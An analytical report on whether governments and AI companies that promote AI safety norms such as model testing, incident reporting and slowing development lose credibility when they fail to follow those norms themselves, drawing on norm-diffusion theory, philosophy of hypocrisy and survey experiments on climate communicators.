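# Whether leading AI states can credibly promote safety norms they do not follow themselves

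## How norms spread, and the ways a promoter can fail to follow its own

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations must unite behind the single principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to use the role to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

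Burnham was promoting a norm, a shared standard of how a given kind of actor ought to behave, whether or not any law contains it. Several governments and companies at the front of AI development also promote norms. They ask others to test AI models, secure them, report accidents and even slow down. Meanwhile they compete to build the most capable models, exempt their armed forces from the rules or drop their own commitments. Whether this prevents them from succeeding may depend on the norm and the kind of failure, although a common view is that they cannot succeed because nobody takes advice from someone who ignores it. Judging whether a promoter can succeed therefore requires knowing how norms spread and exactly what the promoter has failed to do.

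### What a norm is and how it takes hold

Much of the research builds on Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm for companies is therefore not automatically a norm for states. When a government tells AI companies to test their models, it implies no duty for itself unless it also builds or runs models.

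Finnemore and Sikkink also separate norms from behaviour so that they can ask whether one changes the other. They look for evidence of a norm in how people talk about it, and on this account a powerful state's excuse for breaking a norm is a sign that the norm exists. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept explaining why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea. They argue that it would have had no need to do so without an emerging norm against mines.

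A norm that succeeds passes through three stages. In the first, emergence, people with strong convictions persuade a first group of states to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, did this for the protection of wounded soldiers and medical staff. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and enters the second stage, the cascade, in which governments quickly adopt it because others have, often without a domestic campaign. In the third stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, as few people now argue about whether women should vote. Many norms never get that far. Temperance, for example, never reached the tipping point, although many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned for it.

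Women's suffrage shows the pattern best. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The landmine ban spread much faster. About 60 states backed it by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the Ottawa treaty by the end of that year. Both norms tipped when roughly a third of the world's states supported them. Finnemore and Sikkink present this threshold as tentative and admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip when they do.

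These histories include inconsistent promoters. Some of the first suffrage campaigners came from the United States and Britain, yet both countries lagged ten to twenty years behind New Zealand, Australia and Finland. The United States at first supported a ban on landmines and then refused the treaty, but the norm still spread in a cascade. So a leading power can fail to follow a norm without stopping its spread. The exception is what Finnemore and Sikkink call a critical state, one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical to the ban, but France and Britain made them and so were closer to being critical. Their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped set off the cascade.

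AI fits this account only in part. A country that gave women the vote lost nothing to neighbours that had not, whereas a country that slows its AI developers may fall behind one that does not. The ability to build the most capable models is also concentrated in very few places, so a third of the world's states could endorse a limit on training such models without affecting any model. The United States and China are both critical to that norm, and a cascade that left out either would have little practical effect.

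### Five routes from promoter to adopter

Campaigners start with persuasion, in which the promoter tries to change what the audience thinks is right or what it believes about a danger. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that groups without power over states have no other tool, and that these groups use emotion as much as argument.

Norms can also spread with less argument, when governments imitate countries they regard as successful. This is one reason Western norms have spread so far. Imitators copy what the promoter does, so a promoter that does not follow its own rule gives them nothing to copy.

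Promoters can apply pressure through praise, censure, aid and sanctions. The World Bank, for example, can press a norm on a poor country that needs its loans. Pressure also works on leaders who worry about how others see them. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research that found Japan more open than Germany to international norms on refugees, because Japan felt less secure about its standing. A promoter with money or market access to offer can apply pressure whether or not it follows the norm itself.

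Reciprocity means that each party complies on condition that the others do. It played little part in the spread of women's suffrage, but it plays a large part in arms control, where a government that disarms alone may weaken itself and change nothing else. When a norm spreads through reciprocity, what the promoter does matters more than what it says.

Finally, a norm can spread because adopters see it as serving their own interests. Dunant's organisation, which became the Red Cross, had to convince military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Adopters who see a norm as useful to them have a reason to comply regardless of who recommended it. A ministry that fears cyberattacks will want tested software even if the government that suggested testing never tests its own.

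Saying that a norm has spread can mean that more people support it, that more governments or companies formally endorse it, or that more of them comply with it. These changes often don't happen together, and a promoter's inconsistency could hinder one without affecting the others.

### The AI safety norms at issue

Five norms come up again and again in the argument over AI.

- Developers should test models for dangerous abilities before they release them. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).
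- Developers should secure their models, both against thieves who would copy them and against criminals who would put them to use.
- Developers and governments should report serious incidents quickly. Britain has made this one of its four "guardrails", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes steps by the White House to set up an incident hotline with China.
- Humans should stay in control of AI systems, which means being able to notice when a system goes wrong and to step in.
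- Developers should slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for this in September, on the ground that work on the risks needs time to catch up.

Safety norms differ in how much a company loses by following them alone. Guarding its models against theft protects its own property, so it has reason to do so even if every rival is careless. But if it slows down while its rivals don't, it loses customers to them. Norms also differ in precision, and Finnemore and Sikkink report a common finding that clear and specific norms are more effective than vague ones. Britain's new cyber security bill, for example, includes a duty to report a serious attack within 24 hours, which leaves little room for dispute about who has broken it. A promoter who falls short of a vaguer norm, such as "keep humans in control", can usually say that it meant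 something else.

### Six kinds of inconsistency

In this report, "inconsistency" means any gap between what a promoter asks of others and what it does itself, and implies no blame. "Hypocrisy" is narrower and means that the promoter falsely claims to hold itself to the norm or to care about it. Writers on human rights and on strategy have distinguished several kinds of inconsistency, though no single author lists all six below.

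| Kind | What the promoter does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Breaks the norm while still professing it | When someone exposes the act, does the promoter deny, hide or excuse it, and leave the norm standing? |
| Contestation | Openly disputes what the norm requires, or whether it is valid | Does the promoter give public reasons why the norm is wrong or means something else? |
| Exemption | Puts a stated limit on the norm's scope | Does the rule itself contain the limit, and who else may use it? |
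| Double standard | Judges like cases differently according to who acted | Keep the facts and swap the names: does the verdict change without a good reason? |
| Compliance from outside | Stays out of a treaty but obeys it | Ignore the missing signature: would the conduct breach the treaty? |
| Acting under competitive pressure | Does what it wants everyone, itself included, to stop doing | Would the promoter accept an enforceable rule that covered it and its rivals alike? |

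After 2001, Americans both violated and contested the norm against torture. The soldiers who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq were not trying to change anyone's mind about torture, but the officials and lawyers who redefined it to permit harsh interrogation were. Gruffydd-Jones (2025), in *Call Me By Your Name*, uses this contrast to argue that researchers have studied open challenges to norms at length and plain breaches hardly at all. A state can also contest a norm without violating it, for example by disputing whether nuclear powers should promise never to strike first, while launching nothing. The difference matters in practice because campaigners work largely by confronting leaders with the gap between their words and their acts, as Finnemore and Sikkink observe. Campaigners can still quote a violator's own statements if it professes the norm, whereas a government that contests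 the norm is trying to disown such statements.

A company that rewrites its own safety policy is harder to classify. Leading AI developers publish policies that state which safeguards they will apply once their models reach given levels of danger. If a company is about to miss one of its safeguards and changes the policy first, it has not formally broken the policy. If it announces the change and argues for it, it is contesting its old standard, and outsiders can weigh the argument. If it weakens the standard a little with each edition and never defends the changes, it has in substance violated a norm that it still claims to hold.

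*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes a way to tell such a slide from honest learning. Researchers would collect all versions of these policies into one body of text, record whether each revision loosened or tightened the rules, and compare the dates with those of competitive events and safety incidents. A slide should appear as increasingly permissive wording and firmer clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals, while learning should appear as danger thresholds that become stricter or better qualified. Researchers would also use the public accounts of people who left the leading companies' research staffs between 2024 and 2026, several of whom described standards eroding over successive releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. The proposal has no results yet. People who resign in protest are hardly a random sample of staff, so the documents would have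 to be the main evidence.

### Exemptions, double standards and the missing signature

An exemption differs from a violation in that the promoter declares it in advance. In *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights*, Michael Ignatieff calls the American habit of supporting international agreements on condition that they make room for American citizens or practices "exemptionalism". In negotiations on the International Criminal Court, the United States sought to keep its soldiers, diplomats and politicians from ever coming before the court, and in negotiations on landmines it wanted to keep its mines in Korea. Other countries also seek exemptions. Saudi Arabia has reserved its position on free choice in marriage and freedom of belief, and Ignatieff doubts that a universal system of rights would exist if countries could not make such reservations.

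The objection to an exemption depends heavily on who else may use it. Suppose a country promotes an AI law that excludes military systems, and every army may rely on the exclusion. The country then follows the norm it promotes. Critics may object that the norm is too narrow and misses the most dangerous systems, but that is a complaint about the rule's content. If the exclusion covers only the promoter's army, the promoter is asking others to accept a burden that it refuses, and the complaint is about unequal treatment.

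In practice this distinction is hard to maintain, because an exclusion open to every army is worth most to the few armies that have advanced AI. A similar problem arose with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as inequitable at a time when only the United States had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) connects that failure with current proposals for a "club" of technologically advanced states to govern AI, which critics fault for entrenching a hierarchy. The question in the table therefore needs a follow-up: which of those allowed to use the exemption are able to use it?

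Britain's cyber security bill is a small domestic example of a government exempting itself from its own rules. The bill will place new duties on health, energy and water services and on data centres, with tougher fines. The government has promised an amendment that commits it to review whether the rules should apply to its own services. For now, only the government has this exemption, and it has acknowledged it openly.

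A double standard means judging cases differently without good reason. Ignatieff's examples are the United States condemning abuses in Iran and North Korea while excusing abuses by allies such as Egypt and Uzbekistan. Different treatment alone does not prove a double standard. Climate agreements, for example, require less of poor countries than of rich ones, for stated reasons.

Even lawyers who know the material well classify the same act differently. When the Bush administration "unsigned" the treaty of the International Criminal Court, Ignatieff called it an exemption. Harold Koh, a law professor and former American official for human rights, called it a double standard in The American Prospect, because the same administration expected other nations to honour the treaties they had signed. Both can be right, since the administration exempted the United States from the rule by withdrawing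 the signature, and it also held other nations to a standard it did not apply to itself.

Koh's 2003 article *Foreword* ranks four forms of American exceptionalism by how much blame they deserve and puts double standards first, above the refusal to ratify treaties. Koh thinks double standards do by far the most harm, because a country that opposes general rules in order to loosen them for itself can end up weakening the rules just when it needs them. Koh reasons from cases and experience in office, without measuring anyone's reaction, so the ranking is an informed judgement that still needs testing.

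Refusing to ratify a treaty is judged less harshly because it often doesn't change how a country behaves. The United States took thirty-seven years to ratify the Genocide Convention after signing it, and Koh observes that nobody plausibly claimed during that time that American officials were committing genocide. Many other governments ratify human rights treaties and then don't obey them, so critics who judge by counting ratifications will misjudge both groups. Ratification still matters because, as Ignatieff notes, American citizens cannot rely on an unratified treaty in American courts. A country outside a treaty can also stop complying at any time without breaking a promise. If a government declined to join a compact on AI testing while every developer in the country ran the tests, other countries would benefit but have no assurance that the testing would continue.

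### Wanting a rule and not following it alone

In 1969 Teddy Green, a Boston hockey player, suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick. Players continued to skate without helmets. One told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear a helmet. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) built a general model of such situations, in which each person does better by making one choice whatever the rest do, yet all would be better off if everyone made the other choice.

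In an invented example, ten companies can each race or hold back. A company that holds back loses 3 points of business and makes the world safer by 1 point for each of the other nine. Each company is therefore 3 points better off racing, whatever the others do. Yet each scores 0 if all ten race and 6 if all ten hold back, because it gains 9 points from the others and loses 3. Schelling's main quantity, k, is the size of the smallest group that gains by holding back while everyone else keeps racing. In a group of four, each company would gain 3 points from the others and lose 3, leaving it no better off than if all ten raced. In a group of five, each would score 1, so k is 5. Such a group is hard to hold together because the five companies that kept racing would score 5 each.

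Sometimes restraint by only part of a group achieves nothing. In Schelling's example of whaling, ships that limit their catch gain nothing, however many they are, if enough others hunt without limit. AI may be similar where one careless developer could cause the harm that the others are trying to prevent.

A player who skates without a helmet but votes to make helmets compulsory is therefore not breaking the rule he wants. He wants a rule that everyone wear one, and he has never said he would wear one whatever the others did. Another player, Don Awrey, did make that commitment. After seeing Green's injury, he announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said. Schelling adds that viewers of Boston television know he does not. By the tests in the table, Awrey violated his norm and the unnamed player in *Newsweek* did not, though both skated without a helmet.

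A secret ballot is an unusually good way to find out whether people really want a rule, because nobody gains by pretending. When hockey players voted in secret, they almost always favoured compulsory helmets, as the Taipei Times (2005) recounted. AI companies have no such ballot, and their leaders speak in public, where it is easy to support a rule that may never come. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and an OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, as saying that "we must coordinate to slow down". Both are calls for joint action, and neither speaker promises that OpenAI will go first.

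Anthropic is the harder case. In Amodei's second essay on pacing, the company asks for a law on all frontier developers with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the access of an employee, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has already committed unilaterally to the outside evaluators. Amodei describes its other voluntary measures as first steps towards the framework. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the proposed law and the voluntary steps under separate headings, and they should be treated separately. A company that asks for a law on everyone and does not yet obey all of it has broken no norm that it promoted, provided it would accept the law.

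But Amodei also says that Anthropic is meant to lead a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible and rivals feel pressure to match them. Anyone who claims to lead by example has made a promise about their own conduct, as Awrey did. Anthropic therefore can't use the excuse that nobody can act alone if it fails to follow the practices it holds up as an example.

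Competition is also a poor excuse for breaking a norm that a developer could follow alone with little disadvantage. It is a strong excuse for not slowing down but a weak one for poor security, since a company that leaves its models open to theft harms itself first. Incident reporting falls somewhere in between. Disclosure embarrasses a company and may help its rivals, but it seldom decides who wins a race, so a developer that campaigned for compulsory reporting while hiding its own accidents would have a hard time blaming competition.

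### Charges of hypocrisy that miss

In July 2026 staff of leading AI companies signed a statement about pacing AI development, and then went back to work on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that they had asked Washington to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools the world could use to slow development later, and had not asked any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they "don't want a pause". Signatories who keep training models are therefore not being hypocritical, though they would breach the statement's norm if they opposed building those tools.

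Dates also matter, because promoters change what they ask for. Until 2026, Anthropic and many other safety advocates campaigned mainly for measures such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data collection on AI's effects on jobs. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that these were not enough, and the call to slow down came only in September. Judging Anthropic's speed in 2025 by the norm of September 2026 would fault the company for breaking a rule it had not yet proposed.

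Some good objections to a promoter do not depend on inconsistency. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that a commercial race to the bottom makes the dangers worse, and wants regulation, but disagrees about who should set the pace and whether an industry may police itself. That objection would apply even if Anthropic followed all of its own proposals.

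## Why inconsistency might cost a promoter its credibility

Showing that a government has broken a norm it promotes does not by itself show that the norm will weaken. For example, a government might ask other countries to test AI models before releasing them, then release its own model untested. The argument that this damages the testing norm has five premises.

1. The promoter acts against the norm it promotes.
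2. Its audience notices, and sees a breach.
3. The audience therefore doubts the promoter's sincerity or its standing, which is the moral right to criticise others or make demands of them.
4. The audience's own support or compliance depends on that sincerity or standing.
5. No other route carries the norm.

If all five hold, the norm spreads less than it would have done had the promoter followed it.

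Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Documents can settle the first by showing what the promoter asked of others and what it did itself. The second needs surveys or press coverage from the audience's own country, since a scandal in Washington may go unreported in Jakarta, or strike readers there as normal behaviour for a great power. Experiments suit the third because a researcher can describe the same speaker with and without the lapse and compare how people rate the two. Most such experiments tell participants about the lapse, so they assume the second premise rather than test it. For the fourth, a researcher has to measure what the audience goes on to support or do, not just its opinion of the speaker. The fifth needs historical evidence, which includes cases where norms spread through pressure or self-interest although few people trusted the promoter.

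The fifth premise is also stronger than the argument needs, which is only that the other routes do not fully make up for the failure of persuasion. Self-interest might still win a norm some support, but less than it would have had if persuasion had worked. Reciprocity is a special case, because a promoter's conduct matters to it even if nobody cares about the promoter's sincerity or standing.

Doubts about sincerity also have different effects from doubts about standing. Someone who thinks the promoter is insincere will wonder whether the danger is real, while someone who thinks it has no standing may accept that the danger is real and still refuse to take orders about it.

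### Losing the right to criticise

Tognazzini's *On Losing One's Moral Voice* distinguishes a lack of standing to blame from other faults in blame. In his example, a philosopher named Joshua publishes a grossly unfair summary of a colleague's argument. The colleague's blame could go wrong because it rests on poor evidence, or because the colleague stays furious after Joshua has apologised. But even if the evidence is good, Joshua has not apologised and he deserves the blame, something is still wrong with the complaint if the colleague routinely publishes unfair summaries too.

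R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocritical blame is wrong because it violates the equal standing of persons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame explains, his argument starts from the fact that blame hurts and everyone has an interest in avoiding other people's disapproval. Anyone who blames another person therefore takes on what Wallace calls "a kind of practical commitment to critical self-scrutiny". A hypocrite breaks this commitment by exposing others to disapproval for an act while shielding himself from disapproval for the same act, and so treats his own interest as more important than theirs. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller go further, arguing that the right to blame rests on the equality of persons, so someone who rejects that equality in applying a norm forfeits the right to blame others for breaking it.

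Critics doubt that equality explains why hypocrites lose the standing to criticise others. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen points to the "hypercrite", who blames himself for faults that he forgives in others. The hypercrite also treats people unequally, yet he hardly seems to lose that standing. Patrick Todd argues that hypocrites lose it because they are not committed to the norm. Vogt (2024) defends the equality account against both objections.

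The dispute matters for promoters because the two accounts can lead to different conclusions about their standing. A government that sincerely wants models tested, but claims an exemption it denies to other countries, has lost its standing on the equality account, though it may have kept it if commitment is what counts. A developer that races while asking for a rule that binds everyone, itself included, does better than this government on both accounts, because it claims no privilege and wants the norm enforced against itself.

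Other philosophers deny that hypocrites lose standing to blame. Macalester Bell argues that a hypocrite's blame can teach and motivate people as well as anyone else's, and Daniela Dover doubts that anybody needs special authority to criticise. People may also ask "who are you to blame me?" simply to avoid discussing what they did.

Wallace's account fits states less well than people, because governments change and a foreign ministry may demand tests abroad that the defence ministry never agreed to run at home. Nili (2024), in *Waving the Banner of Democracy*, grants that conflicting motives and plans can make it hard to call a collective hypocritical, but thinks many of these difficulties are avoidable.

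Even if Wallace is right, a government can do much to promote norms without standing to criticise others. Wallace distinguishes criticism from advice. A government that condemns another country for releasing an untested model is criticising, and the other country can fairly raise that government's own record in reply. But a government does not need a clean record to share information, such as its testing methods or a dangerous flaw it has found in a widely used model.

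### Why a hypocrite's warning can still be correct

Ori Herstein's account of standing helps to explain why a promoter's loss of standing doesn't affect whether its claims are true. A developer already has reasons to test its models, such as the harm a faulty model could do. If someone demands testing, the demand itself is another reason. Herstein argues that if the demand comes from a hypocrite, the developer may ignore it without considering its merits. But the developer's original reasons for testing are still as good as before.

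A speaker's conduct can still be evidence about what the speaker says. Aikin (2008) argues in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* that it may cast doubt on the speaker's sincerity or competence, or suggest that the proposal is impractical. A developer that calls for incident reporting but never files a report may not believe in reporting, may not understand what it involves, or may have found it too burdensome. Only the last of these would be a reason to reject the norm, and it would be just as good a reason if the finding came from a company that did file reports.

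Inconsistency can even support a warning. Aikin discusses former American vice president Al Gore, who campaigned against heavy energy use but could not avoid it entirely, even though he had a strong motive to escape the charge of hypocrisy and the best means of doing so. Aikin thinks this shows how far the whole system has to change, and he suggests that Gore should answer the charge with "Exactly!"

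AI companies can make a similar argument when they cite their own racing as proof that only a rule for everyone will work. This defense holds only to the extent that the speaker really had no choice. According to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016), Al Gore's critics pointed to a home that used far more energy than the national average. No energy system forces anyone to live in such a home. Outsiders have a harder time judging how much restraint an AI company could afford, because much of the evidence is in its private accounts.

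### How much racing should count against a warning

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a developer's conduct should affect its credibility, meaning how much others believe its claims about a risk. A government initially puts the chance that advanced AI poses a severe risk at 0.5. A better-informed developer then issues a warning. Developers sometimes miss real dangers and sometimes exaggerate, so the government puts the chance of a warning at 0.9 if the risk is severe and 0.4 if it is not. After the warning, the developer either races or holds back.

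| What the government sees | Chance if the risk is severe | Chance if it is not | Government's belief that the risk is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer warns | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Having warned, it races | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Having warned, it holds back | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule. The chance of a severe risk and a warning together is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance of a warning without a severe risk is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. After a warning, the belief that the risk is severe is therefore 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69. If the developer then races, the two chances become 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 and 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the belief falls to 0.315 / 0.505 = 0.62. If it holds back, they become 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 and 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the belief rises to 0.135 / 0.145 = 0.93.

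If the developer races, the government loses about a third of the worry that the warning added, but it remains more worried than it was before the warning. Restraint has a much larger effect because the government did not expect it, having put the chance of racing at 0.78 after the warning. Restraint here is a costly signal, an act that an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating.

The calculation assumes that once the government knows whether the risk is severe, a developer's warning gives it no further information about whether that developer will race. This may well be false. Some developers might invent a danger to burden their rivals with regulation, and they would certainly keep racing. If every false warning came from such a developer, racing would lower the government's belief that the risk is severe slightly further, to 0.61, and restraint would prove the warning true. Alternatively,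 developers who see a severe risk and speak up may be more conscientious than those who see it and stay silent. If only half of those who spoke up would race, racing after a warning would lower the belief to 0.54.

Competition matters even more. Racing is evidence against a warning only to the extent that a developer would be less likely to race if it knew the risk was severe. Suppose rivals are so close behind that even a sincere and frightened developer would have a 0.95 probability of racing. The government would then consider racing equally likely whether or not the developer knew the risk was severe, and its belief would stay at 0.69. Now suppose the developer has no rivals and would have only a 0.1 probability of racing if it knew the risk was severe. Seeing it race would then lower the government's belief to 0.19, well below the starting point.

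Fierce competition can explain why a company races its rivals despite its own warning, but it does little to explain poor security. A company that leaves its models open to theft therefore gives listeners a better reason to doubt its warning than one that only races.

### What people hold against hypocrites

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people object to hypocrisy. People may dislike the mismatch between words and actions itself, or they may see hypocrites as weak-willed or as knowingly doing wrong. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers and colleagues propose instead that people feel deceived. Someone who condemns an act implies that he does not commit it and gains a good reputation from the implication, so if he does commit it, he has sent a false signal about himself.

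Five online studies tested the idea. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people read about four possible wrongs: an athlete taking drugs, a student cheating in a chemistry exam, an employee missing a team's deadline and a member of a hiking club being unfaithful. Sometimes the character participants rated condemned the act, and sometimes another character did. Condemning the act improved a character's ratings, but only when participants had no information about how that character actually behaved. In the second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

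The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Its 451 participants rated characters who did things such as downloading music illegally after condemning the practice, denying that they did it, or making no comment. On average, they rated the hypocrites about 32, the liars 36 and those who made no comment 45, with higher ratings meaning a better opinion. Both hypocrites and liars scored clearly lower than those who made no comment, but the small gap between hypocrites and liars is less certain.

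The fourth study is the most relevant to AI companies. It tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes commit it. Participants rated them no worse than people who committed the act and condemned nobody. In the fifth study, hypocrites confessed to a different but equally serious wrong, and this did not improve their ratings. A speaker therefore has to correct the specific false impression that they avoid the act they condemn, because a general show of humility is not enough.

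If this carries over to promoters, a company that says openly "we are racing, and we think that somebody should stop us all" avoids most of the penalty for hypocrisy but not the penalty for racing, since honest hypocrites still did no better than other wrongdoers. Nili, writing about democracies that impose sanctions on autocracies, asks why a charge of hypocrisy keeps some of its force even after the accused admits the fault. One possible answer, based on Wallace's account, is that a confession ends the deception, but a promoter that confesses, carries on and still blames only others is claiming the same privilege as before.

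Jordan and colleagues measured what participants thought of private individuals who cheat, download music or miss deadlines. The results support the third premise of the argument, but the researchers did not ask whether participants became more tolerant of cheating after meeting a hypocrite who condemned it.

### Climate researchers with large houses

After a seminar by Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people think about energy, an audience member asked why anyone should listen to a speaker who had flown there. According to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, Attari thought the question irrelevant but went on to study how much a speaker's own behavior matters to audiences. The resulting experiments also test whether people follow the speaker's advice, so they bear more directly on the fourth premise.

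In 2016 Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans. Participants imagined a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised the audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. Each then read one of 18 descriptions of the researcher's own habits. A large house with high bills damaged the researcher's credibility more than frequent flying did, even though flying usually makes up far more of a researcher's emissions. Carbon offsets, payments that fund emissions cuts elsewhere, only partly helped.

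Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, suggest that many people may excuse a communicator's flying because the job seems to require it. If so, audiences allow for pressure much as the Bayesian listener does, and may forgive a company more readily for racing than for neglecting its own security. Nobody has tested this directly on AI companies.

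The 2019 work extended the question from personal habits to public policy. In May 2017, 3,646 Americans each read about a researcher who recommended one of six policies:

- regulating carbon dioxide
- taxing it
- building nuclear power stations
- stabilising the population
- investing in renewable energy
- improving public transport

The study randomly assigned respondents to learn that the researcher had either a modest, efficient home or a large, wasteful one. On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the wasteful one. In the 2016 surveys, the corresponding averages were 0.55 and 0.00.

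The wasteful home had a much smaller effect on support for the researcher's recommended policy, lowering it by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from chance. As a share of each scale's length, the researcher's home shifted credibility by more than a fifth and policy support by about a twentieth.

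Part of the large effect on credibility may also come from how Attari and colleagues measured it. One of the six statements in their scale was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with the advice. Rejecting that statement after reading about the wasteful home shows only that a participant understood the story. If every participant had swung from full agreement to full disagreement on this item alone, the average would have fallen by 0.33; it actually fell by 0.44. Such a complete swing is unlikely, and answers to the six items tended to move together, so participants probably also lost trust in the researcher.

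Attari and colleagues also report that credibility and support were closely related. Of the 34 participants who gave the researcher very low credibility, 26 opposed a carbon tax, whereas 69 of the 81 who gave very high credibility supported it. But the study randomised the researcher's home, not the participants' trust. People who already favour a carbon tax are likely to think well of anyone who recommends one, so these figures cannot show how much support a researcher loses by losing credibility, and the 0.2 points are better evidence of that.

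A separate survey of 1,772 people tested whether a researcher could regain credibility by reforming. Some participants read that the researcher had made either small changes (efficient light bulbs and a lower thermostat) or large ones (a smaller house and solar panels). Both restored credibility to roughly the level of a researcher who had always lived modestly.

The main weakness of these studies for the fourth premise is that they measured intentions and opinions. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) came closer to measuring behaviour. In the larger of its two studies, 706 Americans read social media posts about politicians who did environmental harm, for instance by using private jets. Half read that the politicians had also preached green principles. The preaching lowered the average acceptability rating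 of the same conduct from 3.49 to 2.83. Participants then divided $100 among an environmental charity, a group that denies the danger of climate change and a neutral charity, knowing that one person's choice would become a real donation. Reading about hypocrisy rather than harm alone made no significant difference to what they gave.

A promoter can therefore lose people's respect without losing their support for the cause. Niella and colleagues also found that strong supporters of climate policy judged hypocrites less harshly than opponents did, so the harshest judges may be people the promoter would have struggled to convince anyway. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people often accuse a speaker of hypocrisy to dismiss a message that threatens them. If so, the third premise sometimes reverses cause and effect, because the audience rejects the norm first and then looks for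 the inconsistency.

Some evidence from real decisions suggests that promoters persuade fewer people when they don't do what they recommend. Attari and colleagues cite research by Gordon Kraft-Todd and others, who found that people campaigning for solar panels persuaded far more households if they had installed panels themselves. Imitation may explain part of this effect, since installing panels is a practical step that neighbours can copy.

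None of these participants was a minister or a diplomat, and Indiana University's account of the 2016 surveys does not settle whether a researcher's habits matter to lawmakers. A government deciding whether to require tests of AI models can consult its own experts and intelligence services, so it should rely less than a survey participant on the character of whoever proposed the tests.

### Hypocrisy between states

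Scholars of international politics disagree about whether hypocrisy harms the order that powerful states promote. Martha Finnemore, whose work with Sikkink described how norms spread, argued in 2009 that hypocrisy can erode a dominant state's legitimacy. When a state proclaims principles, others can judge it by them, and each breach they expose weakens its authority and adds to the pressure to comply. But Finnemore does not ask for perfect consistency. *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* (Millar, 2024) reports that Finnemore compares a judicious use of hypocrisy to good manners, which help states reconcile their ideals with their interests.

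In 2013 Finnemore and Henry Farrell applied the argument to the secret American documents leaked by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. Drezner's *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics* quotes their view that the leaks were dangerous more because they provided documented proof than because they revealed new information. The proof made it harder for allies to overlook what the United States was doing and easier for adversaries to justify doing the same. The leaks made the second of the five premises true for governments that had preferred not to notice.

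Drezner thinks Farrell and Finnemore exaggerated the damage, because American politicians often admit past errors and promise to do better, and foreigners can see that the American public disapproves too. Yet he also gives an example in which inconsistency did hurt. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the strongest American appeal to other countries was that no state may annex territory by force. Drezner concludes that the United States had undercut this appeal by recognising Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's annexation of Western Sahara in 2020. But many of the countries it was trying to persuade have disputed or awkward borders of their own, which gives them reason to defend the rule against annexation whatever they think of the United States. The fifth premise is therefore doubtful here.

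Stephen Krasner regards hypocrisy as an ordinary part of relations between states. Leaders profess what is appropriate but act otherwise when their interests require it. His main example is sovereignty, a principle that states constantly violate even though the state system cannot do without it. Nils Brunsson's research on Swedish local government similarly explains how an organisation can satisfy people who want incompatible things by endorsing what some of them want and doing what others want. On this view, a norm that humans must control AI could survive many breaches, but perhaps only in words. Millar points out that states still profess a responsibility to protect populations from mass atrocities, although they have failed to invoke it in many cases.

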